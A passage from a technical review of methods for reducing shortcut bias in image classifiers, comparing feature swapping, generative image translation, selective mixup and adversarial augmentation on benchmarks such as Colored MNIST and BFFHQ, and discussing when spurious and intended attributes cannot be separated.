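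Training can reduce that loss by shrinking b, so that C_i relies less on z_b, or by making z_i a stronger signal of age. Over many batches it will do both, since a shuffled z_b is as likely to come from the wrong class as from the right one. Lee and colleagues wanted the stronger z_i because it means that E_i is learning about age from thousands of aligned faces that could otherwise have been classified by gender alone.

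The formula also shows that exchanging z_b has no effect once b is zero. C_i then has the same output for the swapped vector as for the original, so the two losses are equal and the "young man" is just the young woman counted a second time. Swapping trains C_i to ignore z_b, and it trains E_i only until C_i ignores z_b completely.

Swapping features also does not remove any gender information that E_i has picked up. If z_i contains the woman's gender, the combined features meant to represent a young man will contain it too. DFA therefore depends critically on how well it separates age from gender, and Lee and colleagues concede that complete separation remains difficult for attributes like these.

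DFA's recombined examples also differ from the real exceptions in the diversity experiment, because E_i only processes real pictures. When DFA combines the shape of a blue seven with the colour of a red zero, E_i has still processed only a blue seven. With a real red seven, E_i would have had to produce the right z_i from a picture with the wrong colour.

### How often a random swap makes an exception

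DFA pairs vectors at random, without checking that the two images come from different classes. With K classes of equal size, the chance that they do is

$$1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

With ten digits that is 90%, so a batch of 256 contains about 230 pairs from different classes. With two ages it is only 50%, or about 32 pairs in a batch of 64. The other half of the BFFHQ swaps combine, for example, one young woman's age with another young woman's gender, which gives another young woman. (The true figures are slightly lower, because a shuffle sometimes returns a vector to its own image.)

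Half is the right proportion for breaking the correlation, though, because after a random shuffle the bias vector carries no information about the label y. If DFA always paired opposite classes, nearly every "young" vector would have a male z_b and nearly every "old" one a female z_b, so C_i could learn the reverse rule.

Training uses both swapped and unswapped vectors, and γ sets the weight of the swapped loss relative to the unswapped one. On Colored MNIST, γ is 1, so the two losses count equally. If every image had the same W, about 45% of the total weight would fall on bias-conflicting combinations. On BFFHQ, where γ is 0.1 and only half of the swaps cross classes, the share would be about 5% under the same assumption.

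But W varies between images, and DFA assigns it awkwardly. It computes W(z) in the swap loss from the vector before the swap. The young woman fits the correlation, so she gets a low weight, say 0.13 as in the earlier LfF example. The swap turns her into a young man, who is an exception to the correlation, but the example keeps the low weight of an aligned one.

How much this matters depends on how good the biased half of the model is. An average BFFHQ batch of 64 has about 32 swapped pairs that cross classes and 0.32 real exceptions. At a W of 0.13 and a γ of 0.1, the synthetic exceptions have a combined weight of about 0.41. The real ones, at a W of 0.71, have a combined weight of 0.23 in the unswapped loss. If C_b becomes so confident on aligned faces that their W falls to 0.0036, the level at which reweighting would balance the dataset, the combined weight of the synthetic exceptions drops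 to about 0.01, a twentieth of the weight of the real ones. DFA therefore makes less use of the aligned images it was designed to exploit as LfF's weighting improves.

These values are illustrative, since Lee and colleagues do not report W during training. The problem should also be milder on Colored MNIST, where γ is ten times as large and nine in ten swaps are between images of different classes.

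### The original results

Lee and colleagues compared DFA with ERM and LfF on all three benchmarks, with three runs per setting. BFFHQ scores are conflict accuracies and the others are average accuracies on test sets without the correlation. The oversampling column comes from their diversity experiment and shows what a developer could achieve by filling half of each batch with known exceptions:

| Dataset | Conflict ratio | ERM | Oversampling | LfF | DFA |
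|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.19% | – | 52.50% | 65.22% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 52.09% | 67.19% | 61.89% | 81.73% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.86% | – | 71.03% | 84.79% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.17% | 83.77% | 80.57% | 89.66% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.08% | – | 28.57% | 29.95% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.82% | 33.08% | 33.07% | 36.49% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 30.06% | – | 39.91% | 41.78% |
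| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.42% | 46.99% | 50.27% | 51.13% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.87% | – | 62.20% | 63.87% |

DFA scored highest in every row. On Colored MNIST it beat LfF by 9 to 20 points. With 491 exceptions it scored almost as well as ordinary training did with 2,449, so on this dataset swapping helped about as much as collecting five times as many real exceptions.

Elsewhere DFA's lead was small. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it ranged from 0.9 to 3.4 points, and at the 5% ratio it was smaller than either method's standard deviation. Lee and colleagues also ran both methods on Nam and colleagues' two versions of the dataset, where DFA led by 0.5 to 3.2 points. On BFFHQ the lead was 1.7 points, or at most 17 faces, since the test set has no more than 1,000.

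The best evidence for DFA in the paper is probably its advantage over oversampling, a comparison that Lee and colleagues do not make. DFA scored higher in all four cases, by 14.5 points on Colored MNIST at the 1% ratio and by 3.4 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, even though oversampling used the true identity of every exception and DFA had to infer it. The training conditions differed, however, since DFA has a second encoder and a wider final layer.

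ReBias, another baseline, is designed for colour and texture biases, and its opponent network is limited to small patches of an image at a time. It beat DFA on Colored MNIST at every ratio, with 87.4% against 81.73% at 1%, but scored slightly below ERM on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 0.5%. A developer who knows what kind of bias to expect can evidently do better than DFA, at least when the bias is as simple as colour.

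EnD, another baseline, uses the true bias labels, but it stayed within about three points of ERM. That is odd, because plain oversampling with the same labels gained 15 points on Colored MNIST. It suggests that EnD was a weak baseline or that the settings did not suit it. The comparison did not include group DRO.

### What each part contributes

DFA combines the LfF weights, a two-encoder network, the swap and the delay before it. Lee and colleagues added these in stages to see which of them mattered, using a 1% conflict ratio for the first two datasets and 0.5% for BFFHQ:

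| Training | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.09% | 25.82% | 56.87% |
| Two encoders and W, no swapping | 74.03% | 27.73% | 59.40% |
| Swapping from the start | 72.29% | 32.81% | 61.27% |
| Swapping after 10,000 iterations | 81.73% | 36.49% (printed as 52.31%) | 63.87% |

The last Corrupted CIFAR-10 figure in the published ablation, 52.31% with a standard deviation of 1.00, is almost certainly wrong. The paper's main results give 36.49% for the same method at the same ratio, which is almost certainly correct. DFA also scored 52.31%, with the same standard deviation, on BAR, a collection of photographs of human actions that the conference paper leaves out, so someone probably deleted the wrong cell when removing the BAR column. With the 36.49% figure, delayed swapping adds just under 9 points over the two encoders alone, rather than the roughly 25 points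 implied by the printed ablation.

Delaying the swap seems worthwhile, as it added 9.4 points on Colored MNIST, 3.7 on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on BFFHQ compared with swapping from the start. Lee and colleagues argue that neither vector has specialised early in training, so exchanging them produces noise. For example, if z_b still contains some of the digit's shape, swapping it would bring in the wrong shape.

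The paper also claims that swapping from the beginning makes results worse, but its results hardly support this. Swapping from the beginning lowered accuracy on Colored MNIST from 74.03% to 72.29%, but the standard deviations were 2.4 and 3.8 points. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ, it was better than not swapping at all.

The wait of 10,000 iterations is also long. With these batch sizes, it amounts to about 47 passes through Colored MNIST and 33 through BFFHQ, which gives the network plenty of time to begin memorising the 96 exceptions. Lee and colleagues used the same wait for all three datasets, although the datasets differ in size and difficulty. They also waited until swapping had begun to reduce the learning rate (the size of each update), so the delay may not be the only difference between the last two rows.

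Although the second row is essentially LfF in a two-encoder network, it scored 12 points higher than LfF on Colored MNIST, 5 points lower on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and nearly 3 points lower on BFFHQ. DFA therefore had 22 points of its 30-point advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST before any swapping. On the two harder datasets, much of the gain from swapping only made up for the loss from the new architecture.

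A plausible reason for the loss is that C_i receives z_b as input. LfF's debiased model has to learn to detect the bias attribute on its own, while DFA gives C_i a vector from another encoder that has specialised in it. Swapping then trains C_i not to use that vector. If this is right, part of the gain from swapping comes from removing a shortcut that DFA's architecture introduced, rather than from the variety of the aligned images.

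A simple test of swapping would be to train C_i on z_i alone. Swapping would then have no effect on C_i or E_i, so any advantage of the full method over this version would come from swapping rather than from removing z_b. Lee and colleagues did not include this version in their ablation. On BAR, the two encoders without swapping scored 51.79%, so delayed swapping added only half a point.

DFA has nonetheless remained a standard baseline, and Seo and colleagues still used it as one in 2026. The evidence for it is strongest on digits and colours, where a network can easily tell shape from colour. For faces, the original gain over reweighting was under two points, and E_i received no new pictures of old women or young men.

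## Translating and mixing whole images, 2021 to 2024

DFA exchanges feature vectors, so its encoders process only the original photographs. A method that produced a picture of a young man or an old woman could train the whole network on it, including the layers that process pixels. Between 2021 and 2024, several teams tried to make such pictures without bias labels. Some trained an image generator to repaint a face, while others blended two photographs or made tiny changes to one.

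### BiaSwap

BiaSwap, the method for which Kim and colleagues built BFFHQ, first sorts the training images. It trains a biased auxiliary model with GCE, as LfF does, and gives every image a bias score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \Big|\,\mathbb{1}[\text{prediction correct}] - \max_k p_k(x)\,\Big|$$

The first term is 1 if the model predicts the right label and 0 otherwise. The second is the model's confidence in its prediction. If the model labels a young woman "young" with 99.9% confidence, her image scores 0.001. If it labels an old woman "young" with 98% confidence, her image scores 0.98. If it labels another old woman "old" with only 60% confidence, her image scores 0.40. BiaSwap treats every image with an above-average score as an exception.

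On BFFHQ the average was 0.008, so a correct prediction with 99% confidence was enough to mark a face as an exception. That average is suspiciously low, because 1% of the faces in this version of BFFHQ are exceptions, and they alone would have brought the average to about 0.01 if the auxiliary model had been confidently wrong about all of them.

Kim and colleagues report a precision of 65.5% (the share of images assigned to a group that belong there) and a recall of 70.6% (the share of a group's images that the method finds). Both figures are averages over the aligned and conflicting groups, and the huge aligned group is easy to get right. At a 1% conflict ratio, they imply that BiaSwap found about 42% of the exceptions, and that only about 32% of the faces it marked were exceptions. The second share works out at about 22% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 95% on Colored MNIST. (The supplement gives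 the balanced test set as the source of these figures, but on a balanced set the averaged precision cannot be lower than the averaged recall.)

Next, BiaSwap trains a swapping autoencoder, an image generator that encodes each image as a content code, which mainly records layout, and a style code, which mainly records colour and texture. The generator learns to rebuild each image from its own codes and to make a realistic image from one image's content code and another's style code. A second network checks the style by comparing small patches of the new image with patches of the image that supplied the style.

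An ordinary swapping autoencoder takes these patches from random places, so it transfers the donor's overall look. BiaSwap takes them mostly from the places that the biased model relies on, which it finds with a class activation map:

$$I_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(u,v)$$

Here f_k(u,v) is how strongly the biased model's k-th feature responds at position (u,v), and w_k^c is how much that feature counts towards class c. A softmax turns the map into probabilities for choosing patches. On Colored MNIST the map highlights the coloured strokes of the digit. On BFFHQ it highlights the face, which is a problem because age also shows there.

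Finally, BiaSwap combines the content of an aligned image with the style of a conflicting image from the same class. For example, it turns a smiling young woman in sunglasses into a young man, keeping the smile and sunglasses and taking the gender from an image of a real young man. Using a style image from the same class is a sensible precaution, because the label "young" stays correct even if some of the man's age is transferred too. The classifier then trains on the original and generated images with ordinary cross-entropy.

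On Colored MNIST at a 0.5% conflict ratio, BiaSwap reached 85.76% average accuracy, against 61.61% for LfF and 32.67% for ERM. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it led LfF by 2 points at the same ratio but was slightly behind at 5%. On BFFHQ at 1%, conflict accuracy rose from 51.03% with ERM to 58.87% with BiaSwap. BiaSwap's most attractive result is that aligned accuracy on BFFHQ stayed at 99.13%, whereas LfF lost nearly 39 points.

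BiaSwap depends on how its donor images are chosen. When Kim and colleagues paired images without sorting them first, most pairs consisted of two aligned images, and swapping between them produced another aligned image. Accuracy fell to 43.04% on Colored MNIST and 45.0% on BFFHQ, both below ERM. Removing the activation map made little difference on digits, but it left BFFHQ accuracy at 51.2%, within a fifth of a point of ERM, so the whole gain on faces depended on choosing the right patches.

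The small number of donors also limits the variety of the new images. This version of BFFHQ has roughly 96 young men. If the sorting found 42% of them, the gender of every synthetic young man came from the same group of about 40 real men.

### Fewer donors, or none

*A2* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of donors to ten. Its method, Adaptive Augmentation, also trains a biased model with GCE, but uses only the ten training images with the highest cross-entropy. It trains StyleGAN2, an image generator, on the whole biased dataset and then adapts a copy of it to those ten images. During adaptation, an extra loss keeps the similarities between the copy's pictures close to those between the original generator's pictures, so that the copy doesn't just reproduce the ten. To translate an aligned face, the method finds the code from which the original generator would produce it and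 gives that code to the adapted copy.

A small experiment shows why they wanted to create only exceptions. They applied random crops and rotations, a routine way to enlarge a dataset, to different parts of Colored MNIST at the 0.5% ratio. Conflict accuracy was 33.36% without these changes, 24.89% when they altered only the aligned images, and 37.07% when they altered only the exceptions.

Adaptive Augmentation had its largest advantage over other methods when exceptions were scarcest. On BFFHQ with 0.5% exceptions, it scored 56.73% on conflicting faces, compared with 50.80% for ERM and 52.67% for DFA. With one exception per class, it scored 47.87% against 39.87% for ERM, but this was still worse than guessing. On Colored MNIST, it beat DFA at 0.5% and lost to it at 1%, 2% and 5%. Only six of the ten BFFHQ donors were real exceptions, so the generator learned partly from aligned faces.

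*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Jung, Shim and colleagues, 2021) needs no exceptions to the bias. It uses StarGAN, a generator that translates images between classes, guided by a built-in classifier. On a biased dataset, that classifier learns the bias attribute, as any classifier would. If the generator has to make a young woman's face "old", it can get the classifier to label the face old by making her look male, for instance with thick eyebrows and a beard. The result still counts as "young", so the generator can be used to change gender even though it fails to change age.

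Generative bias transformation trains the classifier on the original and the translated image with the same label. A contrastive loss pulls the features of the two versions together and pushes them away from those of other images in the batch. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 0.5%, ERM reached 20.87%, the translated images alone raised this to 26.24%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 31.50%. The contrastive loss did not help without the translated images.

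Jung and colleagues then removed every exception from the training sets, leaving BiaSwap without donors and LfF with nothing to upweight:

| Dataset, no exceptions | ERM | LfF | DFA | Generative bias transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 12.53% | 13.16% | 11.65% | 96.16% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 16.05% | 15.88% | 18.76% | 28.44% |
| BFFHQ | 37.93% | 39.67% | 38.13% | 48.80% |

The Colored MNIST result comes close to the accuracy of a network trained on unbiased digits. The BFFHQ result is below the 50% expected from guessing, and the paper's appendix gives only 42.80% for the same experiment (and 31.24% for Corrupted CIFAR-10).

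The weak result on faces probably comes from the method's assumption that the generator changes the bias attribute but not the intrinsic one. Jung and colleagues tested this assumption with a separate classifier for each attribute, trained on unbiased data. On Colored MNIST, the translated images took on the target class's colour but not its digit. On BFFHQ, the difference between the two attributes was fairly small, which suggests that the generator changed people's apparent age as well as their gender. Every face that it makes look older keeps the label "young", so the new training data contain errors.

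Generative bias transformation also falls behind when the training data contains more real exceptions, because it gives them no extra weight. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% exceptions, it scored 42.75%, while LfF scored 48.49%. Combining the two methods gave 52.31%.

### SelecMix

Training the generators takes a lot of compute, and they may alter the wrong attribute. *SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with mixup, a standard technique that blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other.

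SelecMix blends only *contradicting pairs* of images. These have either the same label and dissimilar bias attributes, such as an old man and an old woman, or different labels and similar bias attributes, such as a young woman and an old woman. When the bias labels follow the class labels as closely as in BFFHQ, each such pair contains at least one exception.

To find the pairs without bias labels, SelecMix needs to measure how similar two images are in their bias attributes. It uses an auxiliary contrastive model, which turns each image i into a vector z_i of length 1. For a pair of images i and k, it computes

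$$p_{i,k} = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}$$

where j runs over the other images in the batch and τ is a fixed setting (0.2). Ordinary supervised contrastive training raises p for every pair with the same label. This would eventually bring old men and old women together, and the vectors would no longer show who is male. Hwang and colleagues therefore multiply the loss for each pair by a weight:

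$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{k \in P_i} \hat p_{i,k}^{\,q}\,\log p_{i,k}$$

P_i contains the images with the same label as i, and the hat means that training treats the weight as a constant. This is the contrastive version of GCE. When q is 0.7, a pair whose p is a tenth of another pair's gets a fifth of that pair's weight. So training is dominated by pairs that are already similar, presumably because they share the easy bias attribute, and dissimilar pairs stay apart.

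One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch and compute the auxiliary model's vector for every image.
2. Choose at random, with equal probability, which kind of pair to use for this batch.
3. For each image x_i, select a partner x_k from the batch. For same-label pairs, this is the least similar image with the same label. For different-label pairs, it is the most similar image with another label.
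4. Draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1, and replace it with 1 − λ if that is smaller.
5. Form the image λx_i + (1 − λ)x_k and give it the label y_k.
6. Update the debiased model on the mixed images with cross-entropy, and the auxiliary model on the original images with the contrastive loss.

After step 4, λ is at most one half and averages one quarter. The selected image therefore supplies three quarters of the mixture on average, and its label gets full weight.

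Suppose x_i is a photograph of a young woman and the batch contains an old woman, who is an exception. With different-label pairs, the method should select the old woman, because she is the face labelled "old" that most resembles the young woman in gender. If the random draw is 0.7, λ becomes 0.3. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the young woman's photograph and 100 in the old woman's becomes 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 130. The mixed image looks like a double exposure in which the old woman is clearer, and its label is "old".

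Ordinary mixup would make the target 30% "young" and 70% "old", so the loss would be lowest when the classifier gave "old" a probability of 70%. Hwang and colleagues object to the "young" part because both faces are female, so rewarding the answer "young" would teach the network the correlation it should unlearn. When the whole label is "old", the loss keeps falling as the probability of "old" approaches 100%.

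### Which pairs, and whose label

Hwang and colleagues compared SelecMix with ordinary mixup and with LISA, an earlier method that also blends pairs of these two kinds. LISA needs bias labels to find them. It mixes the labels as well as the images and does not favour either image, so for a fair comparison they also gave SelecMix the true bias labels:

| Training | Bias labels | Colored MNIST, 1% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | BFFHQ, 0.5% |
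|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 50.51% | 26.10% | 56.20% |
| Ordinary mixup | no | 46.19% | 25.48% | 52.80% |
| SelecMix, same-label pairs only | no | 74.59% | 41.38% | 66.20% |
| SelecMix, different-label pairs only | no | 81.87% | 37.74% | 70.33% |
| SelecMix, both kinds | no | 83.55% | 41.87% | 71.60% |
| LISA, both kinds | yes | 74.42% | 38.18% | 65.20% |
| SelecMix, both kinds | yes | 83.38% | 41.66% | 75.00% |

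Ordinary mixup lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations of dataset and conflict ratio. Adding it to LfF lowered accuracy in all nine, by as much as 20 points. This makes sense because about 99% of random pairs in BFFHQ consist of two aligned faces. Blending a young woman with an old man mixes the genders and the age labels in the same proportions, so the correlation between age and gender remains.

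Giving SelecMix the true bias labels barely changed its accuracy on the first two datasets but added 3.4 points on BFFHQ, so the auxiliary model chose pairs well enough except on faces. When Hwang and colleagues combined SelecMix with LfF on Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 43.68% to 38.05% if LfF's biased model selected the pairs instead of the contrastively trained auxiliary model. The drop was largest for different-label pairs, probably because a model trained to separate the classes is not designed to recognise what two classes have in common.

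The comparison with LISA shows the value of using a single unmixed label and giving the selected image more weight. With only different-label pairs, LISA reached 58.93% on BFFHQ, while SelecMix with bias labels reached 77.40%. On Colored MNIST, with both same-label and different-label pairs, the gap shrank from nearly 10 points when exceptions made up 0.5% of the training data to 1.5 points when they made up 5%.

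SelecMix also beat LfF (65.60%) and DFA (61.60%) in Hwang and colleagues' own runs on BFFHQ. Its gains over ERM were smaller on UTKFace, another face dataset. It added 2.9 points when the label was gender and the bias attribute was age, and less than one point in the other three tasks.

Mislabelled images are a serious problem for any method that looks for exceptions. In Colored MNIST, a red 0 with the label "7" breaks the correlation between colour and label just as a real red 7 does. Hwang and colleagues replaced the labels of 0.5% to 5% of the training images with random ones, in versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% exceptions. At 5%, wrong labels outnumbered real exceptions by more than four to one. SelecMix remained more accurate than the baselines. They attribute this to mixup's known robustness but did not test that explanation. It is a little surprising, because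 SelecMix should select a mislabelled image as readily as a real exception and then keep its wrong label unmixed.

The SelecMix paper acknowledges that the method could make the final classifier more biased if the bias attribute is not easier to learn than the intrinsic attribute, because the auxiliary model will then group images by the intrinsic attribute.

### Hidden upweighting

Hwang and colleagues note that SelecMix implicitly upweights the exceptions because it selects them so often. The effect is large. Suppose a BFFHQ batch of 64 contains one old woman and the auxiliary model works perfectly. SelecMix will pair her image with all of the 32 or so young women if it uses different-label pairs, or with all of the old men if it uses same-label pairs. Either way, her image supplies most of the pixels and the whole label for about half of the mixed images.

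An average batch contains only 0.16 old women and 0.16 young men, so most batches have no exception to select. Over all of training, exceptions would still dominate about 15% of the mixed images, though they make up only 0.5% of the originals. This amounts to upweighting exceptions by a factor of 30, with a different aligned face blended in each time.

SelecMix reverses the original idea of recombination. BiaSwap takes most of a picture from an aligned image, to use the variety of the aligned majority, whereas SelecMix takes most of it from one of the 96 exceptions. In a different-label pair, the aligned face has the wrong age for the label, so it gives the network no information about what that label looks like. Yet on BFFHQ these pairs worked better than same-label pairs.

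Upweighting cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the diversity experiment of Lee and colleagues, filling half of every batch with known exceptions gave 67.19% on Colored MNIST and 33.08% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, with exceptions making up 1% of each training set. SelecMix with bias labels reached 83.38% and 41.66% in the same settings, and the ERM scores in the two papers were within two points of each other. The blended faces probably act as noise that makes the exceptions harder to memorise, because a network that sees the same old woman with a different face faintly blended in each time cannot rely on matching exact pixels.

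*Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino, 2024) also blends exceptions with aligned images, but it identifies the exceptions from their prediction history. The method trains an ordinary network and gives every image a starting weight of 1. Every five epochs, it lowers the weights of images that the network often got wrong. An image with four correct predictions out of five keeps its weight, while an image with none loses 0.8. This further slows the learning of difficult images, and those that the network never classifies correctly become the estimated exceptions.

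The second change replaces the fixed rule for the mixing proportion, λ, with a small network. This network takes the features of both images and outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, from which the method draws λ. The network is trained to make the mixed image as hard as possible to classify, while the classifier is trained to classify it correctly. A weak extra penalty steers the mixture towards the exception. Unlike SelecMix, the method also blends the labels.

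Learning the proportion turned out to matter little. Compared with a fixed distribution, it added between 0.4 and 1.3 points across four datasets. The choice of images mattered much more, as a comparison with fixed mixing on Corrupted CIFAR-10 shows:

| Images blended | Average accuracy, 0.5% | Conflict accuracy, 0.5% | Average accuracy, 5% | Conflict accuracy, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 27.1% | 58.8% | 55.3% |
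| Random pairs | 35.2% | 34.4% | 44.2% | 42.1% |
| Two aligned images | 32.0% | 27.5% | 35.2% | 29.7% |
| Two exceptions | 40.4% | 42.5% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| One aligned image and one exception | 43.1% | 42.7% | 63.8% | 63.3% |

Blending exceptions with aligned images instead of with each other raised conflict accuracy by only 0.2 points at both ratios, so the variety of the aligned majority, the supposed advantage of recombination, added little. Blending with aligned images did improve accuracy on aligned test images, which explains the higher averages. The comparison is imperfect because the estimated exceptions included some aligned images, but like the SelecMix results, it suggests that mixing helps mainly by making better use of the exceptions.

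Accuracy therefore still depends heavily on how well the training examples are split. At the 0.5% ratio, learnable mixing reached 49.0% average accuracy with a perfect split, 43.7% with a split based on prediction history and 21.5% with a random split. Morerio and colleagues also report that it beat SelecMix by nearly 6 points at this ratio, but they started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hwang and colleagues mention pretraining only for UTKFace, so it may account for part of the lead.

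### Misleading the biased model

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *BiasAdv*, used neither a generator nor a second image. They changed each training image slightly so that a biased auxiliary model would get it wrong. This is an adversarial attack, a technique better known for fooling classifiers with changes that people can hardly see. The altered image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\tilde x = x + \epsilon}\big[\,\mathrm{CE}_b(\tilde x, y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}_d(\tilde x, y)\,\big]$$

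where ε is a small change to the pixels, and CE_b and CE_d are the losses of the biased and debiased models, as in LfF. The first term rewards changes that mislead the biased model. The second penalises changes that also mislead the debiased one, which should protect the intrinsic attribute. The method finds ε in a few small steps (five for BFFHQ), each in the direction that raises the bracketed expression fastest.

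In an example from BFFHQ, both models classified a man as "old" with 99% confidence. After the attack, the biased model classified him as "young" with 99% confidence, while the debiased model still classified him as "old" with 97%. He looks exactly the same to a person, but Lim and colleagues argue that to the network he resembles an old woman. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the debiased model's features, in which such altered images lie among the real exceptions. Such plots can be misleading, and the ablation provides better evidence.

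BiasAdv works alongside reweighting. If an image has weight W, its altered copy has weight β(1 − W), where β is a setting (0.5 for BFFHQ). In the LfF example, the young woman's image has a weight of 0.13, so its altered copy gets 0.44. The old woman's image has a weight of 0.71, so its copy gets 0.15. This avoids a problem with DFA, which gives a synthetic exception the low weight of the aligned image it came from.

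On BFFHQ, adding BiasAdv to LfF raised conflict accuracy from 62.97% to 72.40%. Average accuracy rose from 75.23% to 81.97%, which implies that aligned accuracy rose from about 87% to 92%. Attacking the biased model and protecting the debiased one evidently both matter. Conflict accuracy was 64.27% with random noise in place of the attack, 60.80% when the attack targeted the debiased model, and 66.13% when it targeted the biased model without protecting the debiased one.

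The benefit was smaller on MetaShift's photographs of cats and dogs, where the bias attribute is whether the animal is indoors or outdoors. When 1% of the training images were exceptions to the bias, BiasAdv raised LfF's worst-group accuracy from 52.78% to 53.47%, a gain well within the variation between runs.

### What each method needs

The six methods make different demands on the developer. The last column gives conflict accuracy on BFFHQ, first for ERM and then for the method without LfF:

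| Method | Image generator | Conflicting donors | What must capture the bias | BFFHQ, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiaSwap | yes | yes | a biased model, for sorting images and locating the bias | 51.03% → 58.87% (at 1%) |
| Adaptive Augmentation | yes | ten images | a biased model, for ranking images | 50.80% → 56.73% |
| Generative bias transformation | yes | no | the generator's own classifier | 52.40% → 56.80% |
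| SelecMix | no | yes | a measure of bias similarity between images | 56.20% → 71.60% |
| Learnable mixing | no | yes | a network's prediction history | not tested |
| BiasAdv | no | no | a biased model to attack | 54.07% → 57.73% |

If the training data contains no exceptions to the bias, a developer can choose only between generative bias transformation and BiasAdv, though Lim and colleagues always tested BiasAdv on data with some exceptions. With a few dozen exceptions, SelecMix takes much less compute than the methods that use generators, but its auxiliary model must be able to recognise the bias attribute.

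The ERM scores differ too much for small gaps between the methods to be meaningful, but synthetic faces seem to help most when training also puts more weight on the real exceptions, the old women and young men. The four methods that add altered images without favouring the real exceptions gained between 3.7 and 7.8 points on faces. SelecMix, which selects the exceptions repeatedly, gained 15. BiasAdv gained less than 4 points on its own and 18 when combined with LfF, which gained 9 alone.

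## When the attributes cannot be separated

Most recombination methods gained far more on coloured digits than on faces, where the two attributes are harder to vary separately. Three problems can stop a method from separating two attributes. The training set may contain nothing to show which attribute defines the class. The encoders may mix the attributes when a better encoder could separate them. Or one attribute may change how the other looks, in which case the method could not recombine them freely even with perfect encoders.

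### Two rules that fit equally well

Suppose a training set has no exceptions at all, so every young person in it is a woman and every old person is a man. A classifier has to give answers for four kinds of face, but the training set fixes only two of them. Four rules therefore fit it perfectly:

| Rule | Young woman | Old man | Old woman | Young man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by age | young | old | old | young |
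| Go by gender | young | old | young | old |
| "Old" only for old men | young | old | young | young |
| "Young" only for young women | young | old | old | old |

Collecting more faces of the same two kinds does not help, because all four rules get them right as well.

No algorithm can determine which attribute is intended if the two always occur together in the training set. Suppose one developer wants to sort faces by age and another by gender, but all the women in their training sets are young and all the men are old. Both developers then have the same pictures in the same two classes, so any algorithm will give them the same classifier. Whichever class it assigns to an old woman will be right for one developer and wrong for the other. Its conflict accuracies for the two developers therefore add up to 100%, so they cannot both exceed 50%.

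The 96% that Jung and colleagues reached on Colored MNIST without exceptions is consistent with this, because their method assumes that the image generator will change the unwanted attribute, and here it did change the colour. A developer who wanted to recognise colours would have got the same digit classifier from the same training set, and it would have named the right colour about one time in ten.

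*Agree to Disagree* (2022) explains that LfF and JTT fail here too because their first model makes no errors for the second to learn from.

Unlabelled images can help, but only if they break the correlation. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) finds several rules that fit the training set but disagree on unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will be used. A few extra labels then show which rule to keep. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) describes a case where hair colour and gender were completely correlated in both the training set and the unlabelled images. Models that relied on different features labelled the unlabelled images almost perfectly, so those images contained no evidence against the shortcut.

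### What a few exceptions add

One old woman labelled "old" rules out two of the four rules: going by gender, and calling only old men "old". One young man labelled "young" rules out the remaining wrong rule. If a network could choose only among these four rules, these two exceptions would be enough to identify the right one. But a large network can also learn to go by gender for every face except the 96 it has memorised.

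Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated how much pressure the exceptions exert. Let λ be the share of aligned examples. Once part of a network predicts the label as well as the bias attribute allows, the gradient that teaches the rest of it the intrinsic attribute shrinks by a factor of

$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

compared with training on uncorrelated data. In BFFHQ, λ is 0.995. A network that relies on gender and has the right level of confidence gives the expected label a probability of 99.5%. Each aligned face then pushes it towards age with a strength of 0.005, and each exception with a strength of 0.995. The average push is 0.995 × 0.005 + 0.005 × 0.995 ≈ 0.01. Without a correlation, an undecided network would feel a push of 0.5 from every face. Age therefore gets about 2% of the normal push, and half of that comes from the 96 exceptions. Without any exceptions,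 λ is 1 and the push disappears. The calculation assumes that the rest of the network still contributes almost nothing, so it describes the point at which the network has just learned gender.

Exceptions are also less informative when labels are unreliable. Suppose age and gender each disagree with the recorded label on 0.5% of faces, independently. Swapping "age" and "gender" would then leave the dataset's statistics unchanged, so the argument about the two developers applies again. *ZIN* (2022) proves more generally that images and labels alone do not reveal which feature is spurious, even if the dataset combines several environments in which the correlation differs. With a record of each example's environment, a method that looks for a rule that holds in every environment can still find the intended rule.

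### Separation without labels for the attributes

Besides the right rule, feature swapping needs encoders that put each attribute in its own vector, which researchers call disentanglement. Hwang and colleagues criticise DFA for relying on disentanglement because it is an ill-posed problem. They cite an impossibility theorem from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018).

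The theorem assumes that images come from d > 1 hidden factors z₁, …, z_d, whose joint density is the product of their separate densities:

$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i)$$

The factors are thus continuous and independent of each other. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the range of z onto itself, for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z and

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

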